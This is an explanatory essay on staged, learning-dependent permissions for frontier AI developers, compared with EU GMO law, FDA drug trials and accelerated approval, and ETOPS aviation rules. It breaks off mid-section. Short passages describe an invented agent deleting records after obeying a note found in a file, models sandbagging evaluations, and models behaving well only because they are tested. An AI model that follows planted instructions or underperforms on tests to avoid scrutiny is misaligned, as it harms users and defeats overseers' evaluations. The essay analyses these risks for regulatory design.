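# Staged permissions for AI developers that expand only after demonstrated safety learning

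## What it means to make permission depend on learning

A staged permission allows its holder to carry out a risky activity within narrow limits, which widen in steps as the holder meets set conditions. Drug companies, for example, must test a new medicine on a few volunteers before they may give it to hundreds of patients. Regulators have created other staged permissions for new drivers, airlines, rocket operators and driverless taxis. They could do the same for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company would start with a limit on its computing power or number of users, and the limit would rise once the company had shown that it understood the risks better.

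The usual alternative to staged permission is a single decision to allow or refuse. *Adaptive licensing* (2012), a paper on drug approval, describes traditional licensing as a system in which an experimental therapy is presumed fully vetted from the day it is approved. The paper contrasts this with learning in steps, through repeated rounds of data gathering and review.

The case for expanding permission in steps rests on what David Collingridge described as a dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology early on, when they don't yet know its effects, but by the time they do, society has come to depend on it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that prediction alone cannot solve this, because surprises remain likely however hard people try to foresee them. The alternative is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what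 happens, and use the results to improve both the technology and how it spreads. But experience is evidence only about the risks it covers. Van de Poel notes that after more than fifty years of nuclear power, the world still has very little experience of storing waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

### The loop of stages and gates

A staged permission starts narrow, with an exposure limit that caps how much harm the first stage could do. Regulators set the limit in whatever unit fits the activity, such as patients, flight minutes, miles, users or computing power. The holder operates within that limit and gathers evidence until it reaches a gate, where someone judges whether the evidence meets the condition for going on. If it does, the permission expands and the process repeats with a higher limit and new evidence to gather. Otherwise, the holder stays at the same scale or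 loses some or all of the permission.

A low exposure limit keeps the damage small, but it also makes rare faults less likely to appear. A first stage without harm is therefore weak evidence that a much larger second stage will be safe. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 over six months. Among 5,000 users, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it harms nobody in that time. If the regulator then allows a million users, the fault will harm about 100 of them in the next six months.

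Staged permissions need detailed terms for each stage. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) presents BLAZE, a system that currently does only digital research, such as reading papers, writing code and running simulations. For each stage on the way to physical laboratory work, the paper lists what the system may do, what evidence it needs, which humans have authority over it, and what would stop it. The stop conditions can end a stage before it reaches its gate. Evidence from one instrument or class of hazard does not allow the system to move to the next stage with another.

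### "Step by step" in European law

The European Union has written the loop into law. *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) governs the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment. Recital 24, in its preamble, sets out a "step by step" principle under which "the containment of GMOs is reduced and the scale of release increased gradually". The next step may be taken "only if evaluation of the earlier steps" shows that people and the environment will stay protected. In practice, a modified crop moves from a closed system to experimental fields and then to ordinary farming.

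The directive also requires companies to pass evidence from one step to the next. After an experimental release, the company must report to the national authority what it found about risks to health or the environment. When it later applies to sell the crop, it must include the results of its experimental releases.

In *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (2011), von Kries and Winter point out that in EU law the principle appears in the preamble, not the working articles, so it guides how authorities interpret the rules but is not itself a requirement. Austria, however, made it a binding precondition of every release. A country can also define its stages well and still set an undemanding standard for moving between them. China has a specific rule that sets out three sizes of field test and requires a report on the earlier stages before each new one, but von Kries and Winter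 judged its standard for approval vague and less cautious than Europe's.

Their most useful finding for other fields is that a company may not skip a test merely by stating that nobody noticed harm at earlier steps, because perhaps nobody ran the tests that would have revealed it. The absence of harm counts only if the earlier step tested a specific hypothesis about the risk. Although European law makes expansion depend on learning, it does not require the company to produce knowledge for the next step, and authorities cannot order a test solely to inform that step. They can only refuse the next application because the information is missing.

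The principle will soon cover fewer plants. In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation on newer gene-editing techniques, reviewed in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). Plants that meet criteria of equivalence to conventional ones will follow a simpler path, while more heavily modified plants will stay under the GMO rules (see also European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Access to the simpler path depends on the plant's genetic make-up, and a company does not earn that access through field trials of the plant.

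### Four conditions for opening a gate

A regulator can let a permission holder move to the next stage after a fixed period at the current one. This condition is the easiest to check, but it reveals the least about what happened during that period. The regulator can instead require a period of operation without a serious failure, or set a test that the holder or its product must pass. It can also require demonstrated safety learning, meaning a gain in knowledge or practice that lowers the risk of the next stage.

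Safety learning is the hardest of these to pin down, and emergency planners have worked on the definition longer than AI regulators have. The UK Resilience Academy's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* (2024) separates three things that people often run together:

- A lesson identified is a conclusion, backed by evidence, that describes a problem, its root cause and a course of action.
- A lesson implemented, or "learned", has led to a measurable change and to better practice, with evidence of both.
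- An embedded lesson is a change that has lasted and that people consistently show in their work.

NATO's handbook on the subject also says that people learn lessons only "when things change as a result of our new knowledge". A documented lesson is a written account of a problem, its cause and the change made to prevent it. Such an account does not prove that learning has happened, because a company can write a good one about a repair that does not work.

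The four conditions can give different results, as an invented example shows. A company called Fenwright has permission to offer an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer, to 5,000 users for six months. In the third month the agent deletes a customer's billing records, which counts as a serious failure under the permit. Fenwright's engineers find that the agent had read an old note in a file, "clear these records", and treated it as an order. They make the agent ask a person before it deletes anything, and retrain it to treat text in files as information. They then test both versions on 400 new tasks containing misleading notes of kinds they had not used in the retraining. The old version follows the note in 60 tasks and the new one in 4. At the end of the six months, the agent refuses 91 per cent of requests for help with computer crime in the regulator's standard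 test, below the required 95 per cent.

| Condition | What the regulator finds | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Time served | Six months have passed | Opens |
| Clean record | One serious failure | Stays shut |
| Passed test | 91 per cent, with 95 required | Stays shut |
| Demonstrated safety learning | Cause found, change made, far fewer errors on new tasks | Opens |

Fenwright's learning covers one kind of failure and has no bearing on computer crime, so a regulator that looked only at learning would let more people use an agent with a known weakness. That is a reason to combine conditions. But if no customer had happened to keep such a note in a file, the agent would have had the same fault, and Fenwright would have had a clean record without finding or fixing anything. It would then have passed a gate that requires a clean record, but not one that requires safety learning.

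This second version also shows that a learning condition would favor companies that have had accidents over those that haven't, if only accidents counted as sources of lessons. The European rule on tested hypotheses suggests how to avoid this. Fenwright could have planted misleading notes itself as a test, before any customer lost data, and the regulator could have given it the same credit for what it found as for lessons from an accident.

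Tests of AI systems have a particular weakness, because a system may behave differently in a test than in actual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, calls it sandbagging when a model or system performs below its real ability in a test, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

### What an AI developer's permission could cover

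Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, uses the term to cover specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its performance. Regulators measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set reporting duties at 10<sup>26</sup>. Both thresholds were set to trigger duties, and neither caps the size of a training run.

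An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Release means making a model available to people outside the company through a website, through paid access for other businesses, or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Internal deployment means putting a model to use only for the company's own staff, either before release or instead of it.

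A staged permission could limit any of these activities. It could cap the size of training runs, as *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes, and raise the cap only after some model at the current size passes evaluation. It could instead cap a developer's total compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes as its starting point that a developer uses 50 per cent of its compute to make models more capable, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research. Because all three compete for the same chips, a cap on the total could reduce the safety research that the next expansion depends on. A cap on capability research alone would require someone to distinguish it from safety research.

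Release is the more familiar place for a gate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" where a regulator could authorise a model based on independent tests, or require the company to do more testing, add safeguards or train the model further. The permission could then expand to cover more users, more types of customer or more tools that the model may operate.

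Requiring permission only at release is late, however, because the company may have relied on the model internally for months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how such models often run with fewer safeguards and wider powers than the versions customers use, including the power to change code and start new training runs. Nobody outside the company sees these internal models, so customers, journalists and outside researchers can't notice problems as they would in a public product. Capping the number of users would also be a poor way to limit exposure, since one internal system with access to the company's training code could do more harm than thousands of chat accounts. Because a company can keep adjusting an internal model without issuing a new version, a regulator would have to decide at what point the company needs permission.

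### Five questions for any staged permission

- What does the permission limit? The unit should follow the harm. Hectares of a modified crop are a reasonable measure if the danger lies in pollen, and a poor one if a single escaped plant can spread.
- What opens the gate? Evidence matters only if the decision depends on it. Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against their developers. Outside reviewers, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.
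- Who judges? Under the GMO directive the applicant writes the risk assessment, and a national authority must form its own view of it. The EU's rules for the largest AI models leave more to the company. It must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but, as Kwon and Casper observe, it decides for itself which changes are material.
- What happens if the judge is late? The GMO authority has 90 days to reply, and the clock stops while it waits for information it has asked for. The company may not go ahead without written consent, so an overdue answer works as a refusal and the company bears the cost of the delay. If silence counted as consent, the public would bear the risk.
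- Can the permission shrink again? On new information about risks, the GMO authority can change, suspend or end an experimental release. Consent to sell a crop lasts ten years at most, and the authority can revise every condition on renewal. But the directive's preamble also warns that living organisms reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a similar position: a regulator can withdraw the permission, but nobody can recall the copies.

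## Drug trials and accelerated approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it on people in three phases, each usually larger than the one before. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a trial at any point and must approve the drug before the company can sell it. People who want governments to license AI models often cite this system as an example.

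### The trial phases

Before anyone takes the drug, the company sends the FDA its results from animal studies, information on how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to review them. The purposes and sizes in the table below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's guide to clinical research. The pass rates come from Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each for one drug and one disease.

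| Stage | Main question | People exposed | What lets the company go on | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | How much of the drug can the body tolerate? | 20 to 100 | A plan for Phase 2 that the FDA does not block | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and with what side effects? | Up to several hundred | A plan for Phase 3 that the FDA does not block | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | Does it benefit patients, and what less common harms appear? | 300 to 3,000 | Results that support an application to sell | 55.0% |
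| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Nobody new | The FDA's approval | 91.8% |

Together these rates mean that 6.7 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. Success rates across the industry did not change in 2025, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026).

The pass rates depend partly on which drugs companies choose to drop, so they do not measure how strict the FDA is. More than 75 per cent of drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, but fewer than 40 per cent did in 2021–23. Chancellor explains that companies now look for early signs of benefit in Phase 1 so that they can drop weak drugs before paying for large trials. They also drop drugs that would work but would not sell.

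The gates between phases are looser than the table suggests. Federal rules allow the phases to overlap (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*). A company may ask to meet with the FDA after Phase 2, but the eCFR states that this meeting is not meant to delay Phase 3. The company must send the agency its plan for each new trial and get an ethics committee's approval, but it does not need the FDA's written consent to begin. The agency can delay or stop a trial with an order called a clinical hold, though it describes holds as rare. The company can therefore proceed unless the FDA objects, until the last gate, where it must wait for a decision.

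The FDA can put a Phase 2 or 3 drug trial on hold if its design clearly cannot meet the trial's own objectives, a power that Europe's authorities lack over modified crops. In Phase 1, FDA reviewers look mainly at safety. In Phases 2 and 3, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), they also assess a trial's scientific quality and whether it is likely to produce the data that approval requires. A company may therefore lose permission to expose more people to a drug because it would learn too little from the trial.

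Even a good Phase 3 trial is too small to reveal some rare harms, so the FDA often requires further studies after approval (Phase 4), typically with several thousand patients.

### TGN1412 and Rennes

On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412 and two more men a placebo. The German company TeGenero had designed TGN1412, an antibody, to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by activating certain immune cells. The UK medicines regulator had authorised the trial, and the dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated without harm.

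Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms came roughly an hour later, after all six had received the drug. Their immune systems released a flood of signalling proteins, their organs began to fail, and all six went into intensive care. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The regulator found no fault with how the drug was made or how staff gave it. The approved plan itself was dangerous. An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff reported to the government later that year, and two of its recommendations changed how such trials start. The group recommended that staff dose one person first and watch for a reaction before dosing anyone else. It also recommended that companies base the starting dose of a risky drug on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, instead of relying on the largest amount that did animals no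 harm. The European Medicines Agency put both ideas into a guideline in 2007.

Laboratory work after the trial showed why the animal tests had been misleading. The human immune cells that caused the reaction carry the receptor that TGN1412 binds to, but the equivalent monkey cells do not, so no dose could have revealed the danger in monkeys. As with von Kries and Winter's modified crops, the absence of harm was little evidence of safety without a test that could have detected harm.

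The trial also shows that capping the number of people exposed is only part of limiting exposure. The cap of eight volunteers was very low, but it gave little protection because six of them received the drug before anyone could learn from the first one's reaction.

Ten years later, a trial in Rennes, France, went wrong at a later stage. The Portuguese company Bial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system, and 84 people had already taken it without serious harm. In January 2016, a new group of six began taking 50 milligrams a day, up from 20 in the previous group. On the fifth day, one man fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five another dose before they understood how ill he was. He died, and several of the others suffered neurological harm.

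Dosing one person first would not have prevented this, because the injury appeared only after several days of repeated doses. French investigators also found that the company had raised the dose far beyond the level needed to block the enzyme. In 2017, the European Medicines Agency extended the advice in its guideline from the first dose to the whole series of doses. Under the revised guideline, companies should justify a maximum dose in advance, set rules for when to stop, and review the data from earlier groups before each increase.

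In each case, both the regulator and the firm learned. The regulator's learning mattered because TeGenero became insolvent within months of its trial, and a lesson held only by the company could have been lost. The guideline passed the lesson on to companies that had never had an accident. But in 2007 the regulators drew the lesson too narrowly, addressing the kind of failure they had just seen. The 84 people unharmed in Rennes provided little evidence about the safety of 50 milligrams a day.

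### Permission first, evidence later

Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition before proving that it benefits patients. The approval is based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", in the words of *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a paper from ICER, a US institute that assesses the value of medicines. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients do benefit. If they do, the approval becomes a regular one, and if they don't, the FDA can withdraw it.

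More than 80 per cent of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The evidence for these approvals is often limited. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 133 cancer approvals that were granted from 1992 to 2022 and later converted to regular approval or withdrawn. The median trial supporting them had 130 patients. Once a drug is on sale, there is no cap on how many people may take it.

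Companies have often been late with the evidence the FDA requires. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues, whose results HCPLive reported, examined 177 confirmatory trials that the FDA had required for approvals between 2012 and 2021. Of the 100 trials finished or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Companies eventually finished 24 of the late trials, a median of 1.8 years after the deadline, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

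The failure rate depends on what counts as success. Of the 133 settled cancer approvals, 77 per cent became regular and 23 per cent were withdrawn. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* describes a stricter count, which followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. The FDA converted 63 per cent of them to regular approval, but only 43 per cent of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. Becker's Hospital Review reported that another 22 per cent were withdrawn and 15 per cent were still unresolved.

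The gap between 63 and 43 per cent exists mostly because the FDA accepts other kinds of proof. It based 44 per cent of the conversions on progression-free survival, the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies, which is often itself a surrogate for living longer. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* objects that a drug may help patients even if its trial did not demonstrate longer survival. This is a fair correction to headlines about useless drugs, but it does not settle whether a second surrogate is good enough evidence to confirm an approval that was based on the first. Precision Medicine Online reports that Joseph Ross and colleagues at Yale examined 37 surrogate markers the FDA accepts for diseases other than cancer and found that most lacked strong published evidence of a link to patients' health.

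Patients take the drugs while confirmatory trials are under way. RAPS's *Study* reports on three cancer drugs that lost approvals after negative confirmatory trials. Before the withdrawals, more than a quarter of patients with those cancers had received one of the drugs instead of standard treatment. In a separate study of four cancer drugs, Catherine Hwang and colleagues found that doctors soon cut back on a drug after a failed trial, although formal withdrawal sometimes came much later, as RAPS reported.

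A company has reason to delay its confirmatory trial because it already has the income that would normally depend on the evidence, and the trial can only put that income at risk. The FDA also found that withdrawing approval was slow when a company resisted. For example, Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, had a negative confirmatory trial in 2019 but kept its approval until 2023.

### The 2022 reform

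In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a company's confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and to withdraw approvals more quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Many cancer drugs remain unproven 5 years after accelerated approval*. Companies must also report on their progress about every six months. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed that a trial generally counts as under way only once it has begun to enrol patients and has a target completion date.

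Some evidence supports starting confirmatory trials early. Ariadna Tibau Martorell and colleagues found that cancer drugs gained regular approval faster if these trials were already running at the time of accelerated approval. In Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025), the researchers add that the most beneficial drugs tend to finish soonest. Companies may start earlier when they expect good results, so the comparison cannot show how much a compulsory early start would help. Such a requirement would also change less than one might think, because companies had already begun the confirmatory trial in 75 per cent of the 133 settled cases. That share probably overstates how often companies start early, since drugs whose trials start late take longer to settle.

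Results since the reform are mixed. On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The company had sold the drug for that use since 2020. In the same month, Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, using official records, that many studies the FDA had ordered after approval were behind schedule or overdue. Those records also cover medical devices and ordinary approvals, so they are a poor test of the new law. A better test will take time, because confirmatory trials in Deshmukh's sample took a median of 3.5 years and many drugs approved under the new terms have been approved for less time than that.

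Stricter rules for accelerated approval also matter less if companies can use another route. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogate endpoints. A company with a regular approval does not have to run the confirmatory trial that an accelerated approval would have required.

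### Trials that nobody published

Companies can also game evidence by choosing which results other people see. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, published a study with colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that measured how much this had distorted the published record on antidepressants. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

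The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51 per cent positive. The published articles also overstated the drugs' average effect by about a third.

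Doctors and patients were deceived because they had only the journals to rely on, but the FDA was not. A company must register a drug with the agency before testing it on people, so the agency knew which trials existed and what they had been designed to measure.

Compulsory registration was meant to give the public the same view. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its organisers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling patients. A US law of 2007 then required companies to register most trials after Phase 1 and post their results, usually within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials covered by the law, 41 per cent had posted results on time and 64 per cent had posted them either on time or late. The government had not yet fined anyone for breaking it. Turner's group later repeated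 its study on four newer antidepressants and found less distortion, though 8 of the 15 negative trials were still either unpublished or presented as positive.

An AI regulator that saw only the evaluations a developer chose to submit would be in the doctors' position. To be in the FDA's position, it would need to know about each important evaluation before the developer ran it, including what the developer planned to measure and what result would count as a failure.

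### An FDA for AI

Licensing for AI models has appeared in bills before the US Congress and in proposals from AI companies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the drug model would suit frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step. Many rules require tests or restrict entry to a market, but the FDA is distinctive because it does both, and each power strengthens the other.

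Their case in favour rests on incentives. A firm will usually be content to launch with less evidence than the regulator wants, so the veto makes it test more. Drug companies also need approval for their next products, which gives even a profitable firm a reason to be honest with the regulator now. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that nobody had much reason to find out how drugs worked before the FDA existed, and that companies did the research because they could not sell without it. The institute, a US research group, takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, but it thinks a regulator may have the most power when approving products before sale, and it finds that the FDA's power drops sharply afterwards, as the late confirmatory trials show.

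Carpenter and Ezell counter that a drug, unlike an AI model, is a definite thing. Every patient who takes a given molecule adds to the evidence about it. A model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and each change can alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product and whether experience with the old version still counts.

Supporters of approval have two answers. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, would require developers to document the changes they plan or can foresee. It would also require a second approval for high-risk applications, in addition to approval of the model. AI Now would concentrate on applications, because a regulator can test a product with a known purpose more easily than a general model whose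 uses nobody can list. AI Now's answer deals with the problem of definition but does not cover dangers that come from the model's general abilities, which exist whatever application a customer buys. The Ada Lovelace Institute's answer covers those dangers but depends on developers foreseeing the changes that matter. A third possibility is to judge the firm instead of each product, as the FDA tried in a pilot for medical software.

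The objection about probability is more fundamental. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. They can define liver damage, count how often it occurs and estimate how much it will harm the patient. Carpenter and Ezell argue that some harms from frontier AI have no known probability, and that there may be others no one has thought of. Testers tend to look for failures they can imagine. Before 2008, for example, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave well because it is being tested.

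The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the exact risks are unclear and would put the burden of proof on developers, with outside audits, trials in realistic conditions and closer monitoring after release. This decides who loses when the evidence is poor, but does not improve the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell themselves give a stronger reply, which is that the FDA did not begin with a mature science of drug risk, and the methods for testing drugs developed alongside the rules. The 1906 law gave the government no veto over new drugs. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries.

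That history supports starting early with registration and reporting, so that a regulator can learn about models before it has to decide whether one is safe. It is a weaker guide to catastrophic risks, because the FDA's powers grew out of disasters that people could survive and study, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI harms may be hard to recover from.

Their remaining objection is that a trained model can do harm before it is sold. Someone may steal it or, as Kwon and Casper describe, the company may use it internally. By contrast, a drug that fails in trials goes unused and endangers few people.

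The objection understates how useful the drug model is here, because a company needs the FDA's permission to give the first volunteer the first dose, well before any sale. The equivalent for AI would be requiring approval before a large training run or before internal deployment. Carpenter and Ezell suggest possibly requiring approval for large training runs. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have developers notify the regulator before such runs, but would require approval only before a model goes to market. Large runs are hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing power. But a regulator would have to approve a training run on much weaker evidence than a release, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Drug companies have the same difficulty with a first dose in humans, and the TGN1412 trial showed how badly tests on a substitute can mislead.

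All of this presumes a regulator that can check what it is told. Even the FDA struggles: companies promised 85 studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. They contrast the thin oversight of AI developers with that of American banks, which more than 60,000 examiners supervised in 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes funding an AI regulator partly through compulsory fees on industry, as the FDA does for drug reviews. AI Now warns that this arrangement makes the FDA regularly account for its budget to the companies whose drugs it reviews.

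## Long flights on two engines

The FDA loses much of its power over a drug once the drug is on sale. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has kept more control over airliners that cross oceans with two engines. After approving an aircraft, it keeps measuring how often the engines fail, and it can shorten the routes airlines may fly.

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if an engine fails over an ocean, the pilots must reach an airport before the second engine fails. Since 1953, US rules have kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at the speed they can fly on one engine, unless the FAA authorises more. The rules for flying further are called ETOPS, from "extended range operation with two-engine airplanes". They limit exposure by capping the diversion time, the longest that an aircraft might have to fly on its remaining engine.

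### From 60 minutes to 330

The first exceptions, granted in 1977 for the Caribbean, let twin-engine planes fly up to 75 minutes from a usable airport, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned two decades of guidance into regulation. The FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, so that airlines could fly twins between the United States and Europe, and to 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) added a small extension to 207 minutes for the Boeing 777, but only in the North Pacific and only when no usable airport was within 180 minutes. The 2007 regulation opened longer routes, and in 2011 the FAA approved some 777s for 330 minutes.

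Airlines had good reason to want these permissions. Between Boston and Paris, the two-engine Boeing 767 burned about 3.2 tonnes less fuel per hour than a three-engine Lockheed. Trans World Airlines spent $2.6 million on each of its 767s to qualify for the 120-minute permission.

Each step requires one approval for the combination of aircraft and engine, and another for the airline. The main evidence about the aircraft is its in-flight shutdown rate, which manufacturers calculate by dividing the number of engine shutdowns in the air over the past 12 months by the total hours the fleet's engines ran. The limits below come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, which is Appendix K to Part 25 of the US aviation regulations. The airline's conditions for 120 and 180 minutes come from the 1988 guidance, which let the FAA shorten them.

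| Longest diversion | Highest rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in | What the airline needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | No ETOPS limit | – | No ETOPS approval |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours | 12 months flying the aircraft |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours | A 180-minute approval, and more experience for the longest routes |

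The 0.05 and 0.02 limits still stood in September 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US regulations.

The rate covers every aircraft of the type, including those that never fly far from an airport. Engineers can learn as much from an engine that fails half an hour from Chicago as from one that fails over the Atlantic, and the failure is much less dangerous. Regulators can therefore use short flights to collect evidence for long routes, but only about faults that also occur on short flights. Some faults take longer to appear. For example, moisture can collect in an engine's pressure lines on the ground and freeze after hours at high altitude.

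A fleet normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before its shutdown rate can support an approval. At the 180-minute limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, it would have five shutdowns in that time. Suppose a fleet logs exactly 250,000 engine-hours in a year. If its true rate is 0.05, it has about a 1.5 per cent chance of recording five shutdowns or fewer and passing. The test is less reliable for engines just over the limit. A fleet with a true rate of 0.03 has about a 24 per cent chance of passing.

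An aircraft with a shutdown rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only if its manufacturer also lists fixes that would lower it to 0.02. The manufacturer must trace the cause of each shutdown and show that its fix works, unless it cannot find the cause or no fix is technically feasible. Airlines must then make the listed fixes before flying ETOPS routes. Boeing and the engine maker General Electric wanted to require only enough fixes to reach an acceptable rate. The FAA refused, because unforeseen problems would later push the rate up again.

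Yet the agency exempted fleets that already meet the final rate from having to fix every cause, though it can still order a repair if it finds a fault unsafe. In effect, a good record substitutes for the safety learning that ETOPS requires of an aircraft with a mediocre one.

### The chance of losing both engines

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, an engine has a 0.00002 chance of shutting down in any one hour. On a seven-hour flight, the chance that either of the two engines shuts down is about 2 × 7 × 0.00002, or 0.00028. The chance that the other then shuts down during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. If the shutdowns are independent, the chance of both is the product, about 1.7 in 100 million flights.

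This overstates the risk from independent failures. Only the most remote part of the route is three hours from an airport, and engines fail less often in cruise than at other times. During take-off they fail 6 to 16 times as often as on average, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003).

The shutdown rate enters the calculation twice, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. At a rate of 0.01, the same flight with a 330-minute diversion has about a 0.8 in 100 million chance of losing both engines. That is less than half the earlier figure, although the diversion is almost twice as long. For this reason, the FAA set a single rate for all approvals beyond 180 minutes. Other equipment, such as the cargo hold's fire suppression system, then determines how far the aircraft may go.

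Nobody could confirm a risk of 1.7 in 100 million by counting double engine failures, since only one would be expected in about 60 million flights. Single shutdowns are much more common, at about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights at the 0.01 rate, by Defense Daily's calculation. The FAA therefore uses the rate of single shutdowns to estimate the risk of a double failure, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the engines fail independently.

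Engines on the same aircraft share fuel, weather and mechanics. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power in North America because ground staff had loaded too little fuel. In 2001 another landed without power on an Atlantic island after its crew failed to notice a fuel leak. The FAA recorded ten cases between 1982 and 2007 in which maintenance errors made more than one engine fail. A mechanic who misunderstands a task can easily make the same mistake on both engines.

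Common causes matter even if they account for few shutdowns. If one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine, the chance of losing both engines this way on the seven-hour flight is about 28 in 100 million. That is 17 times the chance of losing both to independent failures, yet the shutdown rate would be almost the same.

ETOPS therefore includes rules aimed at common causes. Airlines should not schedule the same work on both engines in one maintenance visit. If they cannot avoid it, they need a procedure to verify the work. New designs must warn the crew about low fuel while the aircraft can still reach an airport. These rules cover known causes. In January 2008, a British Airways 777 lost thrust in both engines just before landing at Heathrow, because ice from its fuel system had blocked the flow of fuel. Everyone survived. British investigators found that nobody had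 recognised this risk when regulators approved the aircraft.

### The early approval of the 777

Boeing applied for approval of the 777 in 1990 and wanted it to have a 180-minute rating from its first day in service. The aircraft would then have no service record at all. In the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), the agency set out five substitutes for that record:

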